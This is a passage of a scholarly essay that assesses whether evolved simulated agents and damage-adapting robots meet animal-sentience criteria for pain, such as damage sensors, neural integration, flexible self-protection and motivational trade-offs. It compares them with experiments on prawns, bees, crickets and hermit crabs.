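Polyworld contains the information that a damage sensor would need. According to Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, an agent's health-energy and food-value-energy are equal at birth, and only an attack can make them differ after that. The difference therefore measures the injuries that the agent has not yet eaten enough to repair. But the program never passes food-value-energy to the network, so the agent cannot use this information.

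A network could partly make up for this. Polyworld networks can contain loops, so an internal neuron could compare the present energy level with the previous one and respond only to sudden falls. But parents also lose energy suddenly when they give some to their offspring, so the network would have to take its own mating activity into account to detect attacks specifically. Such a detector could evolve, but nobody has reported one, and the published analyses of Polyworld networks did not look for it.

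Yaeger observed agents speeding up or fighting back when attacked, but this does not establish that they sense damage, because they may be responding to the sight of the attacker's red body. In later experiments, Williams supplied a response to red himself by starting his populations with agents that already tended to avoid it.

The touch receptor in Framsticks is an ordinary touch sensor, because its value rises steadily with pressure. A user could connect it to a Framsticks threshold neuron set close to the force that breaks a stick. The pair would imitate a mechanical nociceptor fairly well and would sit at a particular place on the body. However, it would be the user's design rather than an evolved one, and Adamatzky's evolved swimmers had no touch receptors. The optional energy receptor measures the energy level but not its cause, so it fails for the same reason as Polyworld's input.

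The Khepera robot's infrared sensors respond even to a wall it is passing safely, so at most they warn of a collision. Its battery input is another hunger signal. In the large grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, the health input also falls with age and shortages. A single attack normally kills, so attacks cannot explain a living agent's poor health.

### An input for damage alone

In *The Evolution of Pain*, Acerbi and Parisi (2007) gave their simulated organisms an input that only damage could switch on. They wanted to study signals from inside the body. In their view, light and food exist whether or not an animal can sense them, but a damage signal exists only if the body has evolved to send it. They regarded pain as an adaptation and pointed out that people who cannot feel it tend to die young from injuries or joint damage.

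In their first simulation, 100 organisms each lived alone in its own copy of a square world with five pieces of food. Each life lasted ten periods of 50 time steps, and the program moved the organism to a random place at the start of each period. At unpredictable moments the organism's body became damaged for 20 steps and then recovered.

The network had three inputs. Two gave the distance and direction of the nearest food and fed two hidden units (neurons between the inputs and outputs). The hidden units fed two outputs for turning and moving forward. The third input, the pain unit, was 1 during damage and 0 otherwise, and connected directly to both outputs. The network's ten connections started with random weights between −5 and 5.

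An organism gained one point for each piece of food and lost two points for each step it moved forward while the pain unit was on. The 20 highest scorers each had five offspring, with occasional random changes to the weights. This continued for 1,000 generations. Acerbi and Parisi ran the simulation ten times and report averages.

By the end, the organisms searched for food when healthy and stopped in 90 per cent of the steps in which they received the pain signal. They stopped in only 15 per cent of all steps, which Acerbi and Parisi say is about how often the pain signal was on, so they had not simply become inactive. They ate less than organisms in a control simulation without damage, as expected given the time they spent resting.

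The connection weight from the pain unit to forward movement became strongly negative within a few generations, while the weight to turning stayed around zero because turning carried no penalty. The organism counted as still only if its output for forward movement was 0.01 or lower. With a standard sigmoid, this requires a weighted sum below about −4.6, so the pain signal had to be strong enough to outweigh almost any signal from the food inputs.

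Acerbi and Parisi give the probability of damage as 0.01% per step, but the percentage sign is probably a mistake. Damage lasts 20 steps, so at that rate organisms would be damaged only about 0.2 per cent of the time, and only about one in twenty would ever be damaged. With a probability of 0.01, or 1 per cent, they would be damaged between 14 and 17 per cent of the time, depending on whether damage carries over from one period to the next. This fits the reported 15 per cent.

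If so, the pressure to stop moving when damaged was very strong. An organism would spend roughly 70 to 85 steps of its life damaged and would lose 140 points or more if it moved throughout. The scores that Acerbi and Parisi plot stay within 50 points, so an organism that ignored the signal would lose far more than it was likely to gain from food.

The simulation also leaves out healing. Acerbi and Parisi explain that resting is useful because it speeds up recovery, but damage in their program always lasts 20 steps, whatever the organism does. Damage does not slow the organism down either. Its only consequence is that the fitness function subtracts points for movement while it lasts. The organisms evolved to stop when the damage input was on because of this penalty, and they would have evolved the same way whatever the input was meant to represent.

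### Evolving the signal itself

In the first simulation, the experimenters decided that damage would switch on the pain unit. In the second, this link could partly evolve, because each organism had an additional gene, with a value between 0 and 1, that set how much random noise the program added to the pain signal. At 0 the signal was perfectly accurate, while at high values it carried almost no information about the state of the body.

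All the organisms started with values between 0.9 and 1. After about 200 generations, the average had fallen below 0.1, and the organisms again stopped when damaged and searched for food when healthy. They reached final scores similar to those in the first simulation, but took somewhat longer because a useful signal and a useful response had to evolve together.

This is good evidence that selection can favour an accurate damage signal when organisms have a use for one, but weaker evidence that a damage sensor can evolve from nothing. The experimenters had already provided the pain unit, its link to damage and its connections to the outputs. Evolution removed noise that they had added.

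For criterion 1, the pain unit is still the best candidate among these systems. Unlike Polyworld's energy input, it is not affected by hunger or effort. But it falls short of a nociceptor in two ways. First, nothing in the organism's surroundings causes the damage, so there is no heat, pressure or acid for a receptor to convert into a signal. The unit responds instead to a bodily state that the program has already labelled as damage. Second, the signal has only two values, so researchers could not test it with stimuli of increasing strength, as Crump and colleagues recommend for crayfish.

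### Where the pain signal goes

An example of the kind of brain structure relevant to criterion 2 is the hemiellipsoid body of crayfish, which probably corresponds to the mushroom bodies of insects. Crump and colleagues describe cells in it that receive information from smell, vision and touch. A strong signal in one of these cells can activate neighbouring cells that received no input of their own, which may help the animal prioritise important information.

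The hidden units in Acerbi and Parisi's network do much less. They combine the distance and direction of the same piece of food, which hardly counts as integrating different senses. The pain signal never reaches them and is combined with the information about food only at the outputs, where the program adds everything up to determine the movement. The network therefore fails criterion 3, though two more connections, from the pain unit to the hidden units, would have created the missing pathway. The network also has no loops, so the pain signal leaves no trace after it switches off.

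Acerbi and Parisi say they cannot really address why pain is felt, but they suggest that felt states "speak louder" than other inputs, and that pain may do this by inhibiting those inputs, such as the input from food. But the pain unit in their network does not inhibit the food inputs. While the organism is damaged, the hidden units still process the position of the food, and the organism can even keep turning towards it. The pain signal blocks only the last stage, forward movement. This resembles a reflex more than a change in what the organism is attending to.

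Other evolved agents integrate information much better. The internal neuron that Floreano and Mondada recorded in the Khepera robot combined the battery level with the robot's position and direction. In Polyworld, internal neurons can receive both colour vision and the energy level. Williams's starting populations had no internal neurons, so any integration there had to evolve. But we can't tell from the connections alone how much a network combines its inputs, and several researchers have tried to measure this.

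### Neural complexity in Polyworld

Yaeger and Sporns, in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, ran ten Polyworld simulations of 10,000 steps each and recorded the activity of every neuron throughout each agent's life. They analysed the ten best agents from each 1,000 steps. Their measures use entropy, $H$, which is the unpredictability of something in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. For a network $X$ made up of neurons $X_i$, they calculated integration and complexity as follows:

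$$I(X)=\sum_i H(X_i)-H(X)$$

$$C(X)=H(X)-\sum_i H(X_i\mid X-X_i)$$

Integration is the total unpredictability of the neurons taken separately, minus the unpredictability of the network as a whole. It is zero if the neurons are independent, and rises as their activities become more closely related. Complexity subtracts something else from the unpredictability of the whole network, namely the part that remains in each neuron when the activity of all the others is known. It is high when the neurons do different things and yet depend on one another. Three neurons that are each on half the time show the difference:

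| How the three neurons behave | Integration (bits) | Complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| All identical | 2 | 1 |
| Two independent, and the third on when exactly one of them is on | 1 | 2 |

Identical neurons score highest on integration even though they combine nothing. The third network scores highest on complexity because its last neuron depends on the other two.

In the simulations, complexity rose modestly but significantly as the agents evolved. Integration showed no clear trend, and Yaeger and Sporns thought the slight increase they saw might be spurious. They suggest that complexity rose because the neurons became more specialised while the network as a whole stayed connected.

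These results are weaker evidence for criterion 2 than the word "integration" suggests. Two neurons can be statistically related because both respond to the same patch of green, even if neither sends a signal to the other. Yaeger and Sporns estimated the entropy of whole networks from covariances, which capture only linear relations between pairs of neurons, so the third network in the table would look like three independent neurons. The measures also do not distinguish between kinds of information, so a high score would not show that the network combined a signal of harm with anything else.

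Williams describes later work that makes complexity look even less like a marker of sentience. Yaeger and colleagues compared ten ordinary simulations with ten in which births and deaths happened at the same times but to randomly chosen agents. Complexity rose faster at first under natural selection, which suggests that it was useful. But the randomly evolving populations had overtaken the others by about step 7,000, and were significantly more complex from about step 8,000 until the runs ended at step 30,000. The randomly evolving agents never behaved adaptively. When the researchers bred agents directly for complexity, it rose much higher, but the agents mostly turned in tight circles and seemed to ignore both food and mates.

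### Integrated information in animats

A different measure, integrated information or Φ, comes closer to measuring how signals are combined because it is based on how a network's state changes from one moment to the next. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) applied it to simulated animals, or animats, that evolved over thousands of generations to navigate a simple environment.

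The calculation starts from how well the network's present state allows someone to work out its state one step earlier. It then divides the network into parts and repeats this for each part separately, ignoring the connections between them. Whatever the parts miss is information that only the whole network carries:

$$EI=\sum_i H\!\left(P^{(i)}_t\mid P^{(i)}_{t+1}\right)-H\!\left(X_t\mid X_{t+1}\right)$$

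Here $P^{(i)}$ is one of the parts, $X$ is the whole network and $t$ is the time step. The result depends on how the network is divided, so Edlund and colleagues try every possible division and use the one with the lowest $EI$ after adjusting for the sizes of the parts. Φ is the value of $EI$ for this division.

Suppose two neurons are each on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. If each neuron copies its own previous state, that state can be worked out from its present one, and Φ is zero. If each copies the other's previous state, both previous states can be worked out only from the two neurons together, and Φ is two bits. In both cases the neurons' states at any single moment are statistically independent, so Yaeger and Sporns's integration measure would be zero.

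A network with a single disconnected neuron also has a Φ of zero, because Φ depends on the network's weakest link and nothing links that neuron to the rest. Edlund and colleagues therefore also look for the group of neurons within the network that has the highest Φ. In one example of seven connected logic gates, the whole network has a Φ of 0.269 bits, but a group of five gates has a Φ of 1.327 bits.

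As the animats became better at their task, Φ increased, and so did simpler measures of information processing. Edlund and colleagues suggest that Φ tracks success more closely than the simpler measures when the animats evolve to use memory, but not when they only react to what they currently sense. Their largest networks had 12 units. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten units and about ten billion to divide sixteen, so nobody could calculate Φ this way for a large Polyworld network or for the 302 neurons of a nematode worm.

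In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), the animats had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others depending on their size, which requires combining sensor inputs with memory. Harder versions of the task that required more memory led to networks with higher Φ. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, explain that integrated networks could fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. But they also selected animats with a Φ of zero that had adapted perfectly to their task within 30,000 generations, so an animat can avoid everything it should without any integration by this measure.

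Giulio Tononi, who worked on all three studies, is best known for a disputed theory that identifies consciousness with integrated information. Edlund and colleagues use Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, only as a measure of how complex a network's function is. A positive Φ is better evidence for criterion 2 than statistical integration is, because it means that the parts of the network affect one another. Φ has no bearing on criterion 1 or 3. The animats' tasks were to navigate and to catch or avoid blocks, and failing to avoid a block lowered an animat's score but did not injure it.

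### Verdicts on criteria 1 to 3

Most of the failures below are real, because the code can be checked to confirm that a sensor or connection does not exist. Little-studied animals, by contrast, may score low only because evidence is lacking.

| System | 1: damage sensor | 2: integration | 3: pathway from sensor to integrating neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyworld | Fails as built; nobody has tested whether internal neurons evolve to detect attacks | Met if internal neurons receive both vision and energy | Fails, with no damage sensor to connect |
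| Framsticks | Fails with the touch and energy receptors; a user could build one | Varies; the evolved swimmer with one receptor fails | Fails unless a user builds it |
| Khepera homing robot | Fails | Met | Fails, though the battery signal reaches the integrating neurons |
| Large grid world | Fails | Probably met, but not measured | Fails |
| Organisms with a pain unit | Partly met | Fails | Fails |
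| Animats | Fails | Met if Φ is above zero | Fails |

The Khepera robot would come close to passing criterion 3 if the criterion were about hunger rather than damage. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms have a damage signal but no integrating neurons for it to reach. A network with both would not be hard to build. The Khepera robot's collisions with the walls could have served as the source of harm, but it had no sensor for them and the experimenters had no reason to add one.

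## Do they protect themselves flexibly when harmed?

Criterion 6 requires a response that is directed at the injury and can vary with the circumstances. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms stop moving when damaged, but they respond the same way every time, and their bodies have no parts that could be hurt separately.

### Prawns, bees and crickets

Barr, Laming and colleagues (2008), in *Nociception or pain in a decapod crustacean?*, treated only one antenna of each glass prawn. Some prawns got acetic acid or caustic soda, some got a pinch, and some got only seawater. Half of the prawns had already received benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, on the antenna. The pinched group had 36 prawns, according to Tomasik (2014), in *COGS 001 Term Paper*, a student essay on the experiment.

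The chemicals caused an immediate flick of the tail, an escape reflex. The prawns then spent a long time grooming the treated antenna and rubbing it against the side of the tank, and largely ignored the other antenna. Benzocaine reduced the grooming and rubbing without making the prawns swim less. Pinched prawns also rubbed the antenna, but benzocaine did not change that.

One objection is that a prawn with acid on its antenna may simply be cleaning it. Puri and Faulkes (2010) suggested this in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, after swabbing the antennae of a crayfish and two shrimp species with acid or alkali and seeing no grooming. The benzocaine result doesn't rule this out, because benzocaine stops nerves from firing and could block a signal that the antenna is dirty as well as a signal that it hurts. Tomasik notes that the cleaning explanation even predicts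 that benzocaine would make no difference after a pinch, although it doesn't explain why prawns rub a pinched antenna.

Robert Elwood, a member of the prawn team, replied in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans* (Elwood, 2012) that a rat licking a paw injected with acid could also be cleaning it, yet scientists accept the licking as a sign of pain. His demand for consistency is fair, but scientists could equally meet it by trusting the rat test less.

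The failure to find grooming in other species is a more serious problem. Barr and Elwood (2024) responded in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, which reports an experiment they ran on glass prawns' eyestalks in 2006 and 2007. Caustic soda made 28 of 36 prawns flick their tails immediately, while seawater made none of 36 do so. The prawns then picked at the treated eyestalk with one or both claws, bending each claw differently to reach it. Benzocaine reduced the picking only modestly, and it was an irritant itself, since 32 of 36 prawns flicked their tails when it touched the eyestalk. The result supports the earlier one, but it comes from the same laboratory and species, so it is not an independent replication. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that caridean shrimps, the group that includes glass prawns, satisfy criterion 6.

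Responses to heat are easier to interpret because heat leaves nothing on the body to wipe off. *Can crayfish take the heat?* reports that every crayfish tested reacted more strongly to a hot soldering iron on its claw than to one at room temperature, and that some grabbed the iron with the other claw. This suggests that the lack of response in crayfish was specific to the chemicals.

In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues divided 82 bees into three groups. They touched one antenna of 30 bees with a 65 °C probe for five seconds, touched 28 bees with an unheated probe, and handled the other 24 without touching their antennae. Over the next two minutes, the heated group groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. The bees touched with the unheated probe averaged 1.19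 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The effect was short-lived. Over the full 25 minutes of filming, bees groomed a touched antenna more than an untouched one whether the probe was hot or cold. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the harm signals may have stopped after about two minutes because the heat was too mild to cause lasting injury. They count the result as meeting a fifth criterion for bees and their relatives, which would raise the evidence to "strong".

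A newer experiment, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, found the same pattern with a stronger design. Each of the 80 crickets went through all three conditions in random order, and the observers who scored the films did not know which condition each film showed. The crickets were more than twice as likely to groom an antenna after the hot iron as after the cool one, according to *Can Insects Feel Pain? New Research Suggests That Crickets Do* (Smithsonian magazine, 2026).

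### Finding the right place is not enough

Even a reflex can direct a movement to the injured spot, and it can do so quite accurately without a brain. Gibbons and colleagues discuss old experiments in which frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords moved a leg roughly towards an irritated spot, and argue that these movements were too imprecise to count. But Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980), in *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body during the Wiping Reflex*, found that such a frog can wipe an irritant off its forelimb and adjust the movement to the forelimb's position.

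The word "flexible" in criterion 6 therefore matters. The best examples come from crabs, which respond to injuries in several ways. Barr and Elwood describe shore crabs that rubbed a claw injected with formalin, pressed it against the shell, used it less, and in some cases shed it. Brown crabs that had lost a claw held the remaining one over the wound when they competed with other crabs. This last response is especially informative because it protects the wound when another animal might make it worse.

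To meet this criterion, an evolved agent would need a response that is caused by the harm itself, suits the part of the body that was hurt, and can change when the situation calls for it.

### Polyworld's dervishes

The simplest protection against harm is a habit that keeps a creature out of danger. Yaeger's dervishes turned in circles, which kept them away from the deadly edge of their world and still brought them into contact with food and mates. Their simulation ran for about 1,000 generations, according to a figure given from memory on *Polyworld Movies*, a page of recordings from the program.

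A dervish does not need to detect the edge to avoid it. Agents that ran straight ahead tended to die before they had many offspring, and agents that turned tended to survive, so the genes for turning spread. No individual could have learned to avoid the edge, because the first contact was fatal. Someone could test this by moving a dervish into a world with solid walls, or to the middle of a much larger plain. If it kept circling there, its circling would not be a response to danger.

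The dervishes' fighting is harder to interpret. Yaeger saw waves of red sweep through the population as neighbouring groups switched between fighting and not fighting. He thought this suggested a tit-for-tat strategy, in which an agent attacks those that attack and leaves others alone. If individuals changed their behaviour when others attacked them, they were defending themselves. But the same waves could appear if aggressive agents had more offspring in one place and fewer in another. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to follow single agents through a wave in the recordings.

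### Fleeing and fighting back

In several separate simulations, Yaeger also saw individual agents speed up or fight back during an attack. An agent that gets away loses less health-energy, and one that fights only when attacked uses less energy than one that fights all the time.

The most useful recording on *Polyworld Movies* is an early, poor-quality clip in which an agent ignores a neighbour that does not attack it, then runs away from one that does. This provides a rudimentary control, since it suggests that the agent was not fleeing from just any neighbour. But the agent may have fled from the attacker's red colour rather than from the loss of health-energy.

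Polyworld makes it possible to separate the two cues, because the program computes every input to the network. An experimenter could save the simulation just before an attack and replay it several times with the same random numbers, changing only what the victim's network receives:

| Health-energy input | Visual input | What it means if the victim still flees |
|---|---|---|
| Held at its value before the attack | Normal | The sight of the attacker is enough |
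| Normal | Attacker removed from the picture | The fall in health-energy is enough |
| Held at its value before the attack | Attacker removed from the picture | The attack did not cause the flight |

If a victim flees only when the experimenter changes nothing, it needs both cues. Erasing the attacker from the picture would be better than blacking out the whole picture, because the victim might react to the sudden darkness. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with many victims and attacks, since one agent could have an unusual network. Attacks from behind would be a rougher test, but they would require no reprogramming. A victim that reliably sped up when an unseen attacker reached it would probably be responding to the loss of energy.

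Even that result would not satisfy criterion 6. The experiment would also have to show that the same agent can choose between fleeing and fighting, perhaps depending on the attacker's size. Yaeger lists both responses but does not say whether any agent had both. Polyworld agents also have no wounds to tend, because an injury only lowers a number.

Bejjani and colleagues' agents have even less opportunity to protect themselves after an attack, because it normally kills them. Bejjani and colleagues varied the strength of attacks in additional experiments, and agents that survived a weaker attack would be better subjects for the test described above.

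### Robots that recover from damage

Physical robots come closer to the crab examples because their bodies have parts that can break separately. Engineers want robots that keep working after losing part of a leg, and they have found several ways to build them.

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions*, evolved simulated wheeled robots that drove towards lights. Each neuron in a robot's network had a preferred range of activity. While a neuron's activity was within this range, its incoming connections stayed the same. When its activity was too high or too low, those connections changed according to evolved Hebbian-type rules. The fitness function rewarded robots for reaching the lights and for keeping their neurons within the preferred range.

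Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, a change none of the robots' ancestors had experienced. The robots drove away from the lights at first. In some of them, this pushed neurons out of their preferred range, so the connections kept changing until the robot was approaching lights again and the activity settled. Stable neurons and good steering went together in these robots because evolution had selected for both at once, but they don't have to go together in a network.

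This is adaptation by an individual, unlike the dervishes' circling. But swapping two sensors does not injure the robot, and the process keeps neural activity within bounds rather than protecting the body. If a robot drove repeatedly into a wall while its neural activity stayed within bounds, the mechanism would not make it stop.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, gave a four-legged robot the means to work out the shape of its own body:

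1. The robot moves its motors and records how its body tilts.
2. A program searches for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. These are candidate models of the robot.
3. The program picks the next movement by looking for one on which the candidate models disagree, since the result will rule some of them out.
4. After 16 movements, the program takes the best model and searches for a way of walking that works in simulation.
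5. The physical robot uses that gait.

When the researchers removed the lower part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and used it to find a new gait. The model explicitly represents where the body has changed. Biologists can only infer such a representation in a prawn from its grooming. The robot used this information to walk, but did nothing to protect the stump.

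*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot walked, an evolutionary algorithm built a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits in simulation. The gaits differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. For each combination of contact times, the algorithm stored the fastest gait it found, along with that gait's predicted speed.

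If the robot slowed down after damage, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured how fast it actually moved. The program then used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relied heavily on the left front leg was slow, for example, the program lowered the predicted speeds of other gaits that relied on that leg. The robot stopped searching once it found a gait about as fast as the highest speed still predicted. It found a good gait in under two minutes in tests with five kinds of damage, including missing and unpowered legs.

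Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained neural networks to model a robot's body from short videos of it moving. Engineers no longer have to describe the robot's parts in advance, as Bongard and his colleagues did. The robot can use the model to plan movements, detect when its body no longer moves as expected, and adjust after damage. As in the earlier work, the purpose is to restore accurate movement.

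### Limping and guarding a leg

A dog with a sore paw keeps it off the ground, giving up speed to avoid hurting it further. The six-legged robot can also look as if it is limping after it switches to a new gait, but it keeps a broken leg off the ground only if this makes it faster. If dragging the leg were quicker, the robot would drag it, however much more damage that caused.

To separate these two explanations, researchers could give a robot a cracked leg that works normally for a few minutes but then snaps if the robot keeps putting weight on it. A robot that chooses gaits by speed alone would keep using the leg because its speed has not dropped, while one that guards its body would take weight off the leg and accept a slower gait. None of the experiments above included such a test, and the six-legged robot could not pass one without a way to detect damage that has not yet slowed it down.

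Animals also tend wounds in ways that have little to do with getting around, such as grooming or covering them. Some of this may help, perhaps by removing an irritant. The robots in these experiments have no equivalent behavior because they cannot clean or repair themselves, and their damage neither heals nor gets worse with neglect. Responding to damage is useful to them only if it improves their performance.

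The robots do well on flexibility, the part of criterion 6 that Polyworld's agents may lack. They try another response when one fails, and can cope with injuries that nobody prepared them for. But programmers wrote the procedures that make this possible. The six-legged robot's gaits evolved, but Cully and his colleagues wrote the rule for searching through them after damage. Only in Di Paolo's robots did the ability to adapt depend on the evolved network itself.

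### Verdicts on criterion 6

| System | Response to harm or disruption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polyworld dervishes | Circle constantly, whether or not they are near danger | Fails |
| Other Polyworld agents | Speed up or fight back when attacked | Fails on location; nobody has tested whether damage causes the response |
| Framsticks | No reported response to broken sticks | Untested |
| Khepera homing robot | Steers away from walls but has no damage to respond to | Fails |
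| Large grid world | An attack normally leaves no survivors | Fails in the standard version |
| Organisms with a pain unit | Stop moving | Fails, because the response is fixed and has no location |
| Di Paolo's robots | Relearn to approach lights after a sensor swap | Fails; flexible, but protects no part of the body |
| Self-modelling robots | Locate a change in the body and move differently | Partly met: location and flexibility, without protection |
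| Six-legged robot with a repertoire of gaits | Tries other gaits until it finds a fast one | Partly met: flexibility, without location or protection |

Framsticks is probably the best place to look for creatures that fully meet this criterion, since its creatures evolve and their bodies can break in particular places. An experimenter could let a collision weaken a stick before it breaks, give the creature's network a damage signal from each stick, and see whether creatures evolve to keep weight off the weakened one. The weakened stick would have to vary between lives. Otherwise, evolution could produce a gait that spares the same stick from birth, and the creatures would be avoiding damage the way the dervishes avoid the edge.

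## Do they weigh harm against other needs?

An animal that flees harm may lose food or a good hiding place. To meet criterion 5, motivational trade-offs, it must endure more harm when it has more to gain. In 2021, Birch and colleagues had no more than medium confidence that any group of animals they assessed met this criterion.

### Hermit crabs and bumblebees

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some species' shells to others. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left shells of the preferred species. Some of those that left then attacked the shell, as crabs do when they fight over one. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, add that shocked crabs were more likely to inspect and choose other shells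 for the next 24 hours, and that crabs in better shells left only at higher voltages.

A crab without a shell is easy prey, so a crab that smells a predator should also be more reluctant to leave its shell to escape an electric shock. Magee and Elwood (2016) found this in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*. However, a very strong smell of a harmless animal also kept crabs in their shells, so they may have been reacting partly to the strength of the smell. The crabs that did leave did so at about the same voltage whatever they smelled.

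These results could come from a reflex with a variable threshold. The feel of a well-fitting shell might dampen the nerve signals that trigger escape. A crab in a good shell would then need a stronger shock to leave, even though its nervous system had not compared the shock with the value of the shell. To show that an animal weighs the two centrally, researchers have to separate its decision from the sensations.

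Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested this by letting bees choose between feeders they already knew. Each bee foraged alone among four feeders, two marked in pink and two in yellow. The two feeders of one colour always held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. All four feeders started at room air temperature, and the researchers later heated the two that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

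When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating reduced the share of feeding visits to the hot ones from 50 to 30 per cent. When the cool feeders were less sweet, the bees used the hot ones more. Landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last, which suggests that the bees had learned to recognise the feeders by colour or position. A bee that picks a feeder this way decides before it feels the heat or tastes the sugar, so it must be using memories of both, and a reflex on contact cannot explain its choice.

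The team later tested the bees' memory more directly by offering unheated feeders that contained only water. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues report in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* that the bees' preferences did not differ significantly from those they had shown with real heat and sugar. But this test used only ten bees, so it could have missed a real difference.

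### The dispute over the bees

A bee could rely on memory and still decide by a very simple rule, in which heat always lowers a feeder's appeal by the same amount and sugar always raises it. A bee that followed this rule would accept heat for a sweet enough drink, and a microbe with a hard-wired attraction to one chemical and aversion to another would make the same kind of trade-off. In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Read and Nityananda therefore look for a statistical interaction, in which the effect of heat depends on how much sugar is on offer.

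Gibbons and colleagues reported such an interaction, with a P value of 0.039 that they later corrected to 0.033 (the usual cut-off is 0.05). Read and Nityananda reanalysed the data and found no support for the conclusion. Their statistical model assumes that every bee responds equally strongly to heat, whereas the original model lets bees differ. Gibbons and colleagues reply that the bees differed a great deal and that the original model fits the data much better. They also find the interaction when they include nine bees they had excluded for not preferring the sweeter feeders at room temperature.

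The case for the more flexible model is convincing, but the result is still fragile. The interaction has the opposite sign in the simpler model, and it disappears when one particular bee is left out. Read and Nityananda (2026) maintain their objection in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception in bees*. A new experiment with more bees would do more to settle the question than another analysis of the same 41 bees.

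### What central weighing adds

A trade-off made in the brain shows that signals of harm get beyond a local reflex. Brown and Birch think such central processing is probably necessary for pain but not sufficient. The human brain, for example, combines information from many sources to control posture without people being conscious of the process. Nobody has established whether people need conscious feelings to make trade-offs well.

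Pain may even make trade-offs harder. In a commentary on the crustacean review by Crump and colleagues, Brown argues that pain captures attention and crowds out other needs. Someone who has just stubbed a toe, for example, does not calmly weigh the pain against catching a train. Brown and Birch suggest in response that pain might interfere with careful deliberation but still drive an older, faster way of deciding, in which the stronger feeling determines the choice.

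They also describe trade-offs that involve no feeling. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. In some species, the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met there. This fixed rule balances the value of the present patch against the chance of finding a better one, but the rule evolved by natural selection and the wasp only follows it. The same explanation could apply to any evolved agent, so it matters whether the agent weighs harm and reward itself or has inherited a rule that selection shaped over many generations.

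### A trade-off in a single neuron

Acerbi and Parisi's organisms, which stop moving when a damage signal is on, show how little machinery a trade-off needs. The paper does not specify how the output neurons convert their input into an activation. Let us assume that they use the standard logistic function and have no bias, which is a constant added to a neuron's input. The output for forward movement is then

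$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f+wp)}}$$

where $f$ is the total input from the food pathway, $w$ is the weight of the connection from the pain unit, and $p$ is 1 during damage and 0 otherwise. The organism counts as moving if $y$ is above 0.01, which requires

$$f+wp>\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx-4.6$$

During damage, the organism therefore moves if $f$ is greater than $-4.6-w$:

| Pain weight $w$ | Food input above which a damaged organism moves | Output of a healthy organism with the same food input |
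|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| −8 | 3.4 | 0.97 |

With a pain weight of −5, an organism that moves at more than 60 per cent of full speed when healthy would still move in the same situation when damaged. To search for food quickly when healthy and stop reliably when damaged, it needs a more negative weight, such as −8.

Now suppose that the organism has a pain weight of −8 and its food pathway contributes 2 when food is far away and 4 when food is close. When damaged, it stays still if the food is far away, because 2 − 8 = −6, and creeps forward if the food is close, because 4 − 8 = −4. An observer could easily conclude that it accepts the downside of moving only when food is close. In this formal sense, any neuron that adds an excitatory and an inhibitory input makes trade-offs, and Brown and Birch describe nematode worms using sums almost as simple to decide whether to cross a harmful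 barrier. The organism's neuron would not meet Read and Nityananda's condition, though, because damage always subtracts 8 from its input, however close the food is.

The fitness function also made a real trade-off between food and damage pointless. Each forward step during damage, however small, reduced fitness by as much as two pieces of food increased it. An organism could gain fitness only by eating more than two pieces in a single step, so selection favoured ignoring food while damaged. The organisms still moved in 10 per cent of damaged steps. If food was unusually close in those steps, the food input was probably outweighing the pain signal; otherwise, the organisms were probably just imperfect.

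Acerbi and Parisi never varied how much a piece of food was worth, and their network could not have detected a difference because its food inputs give only distance and direction.

### Evolved hunger, thirst and responses to danger

Saglimbeni and Parisi (2011), in *Input from the External Environment and Input from within the Body*, evolved organisms that had to balance two needs, food and water. In some environments, the organisms behaved appropriately without any information about their own energy and water levels, but in others they needed internal signals of hunger and thirst. Perhaps where food and water are mixed together, an organism can get enough of both by approaching whatever is nearest, but where they are far apart, it has to know which one it is short of.

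An agent can therefore appear to balance its needs without having any information about them. The Khepera homing robot is a clearer case of balancing needs, because its battery level determined whether it drove to the charger. But criterion 5 is about weighing harm against other needs, and neither the robot nor the organisms had to risk harm to get what they needed.

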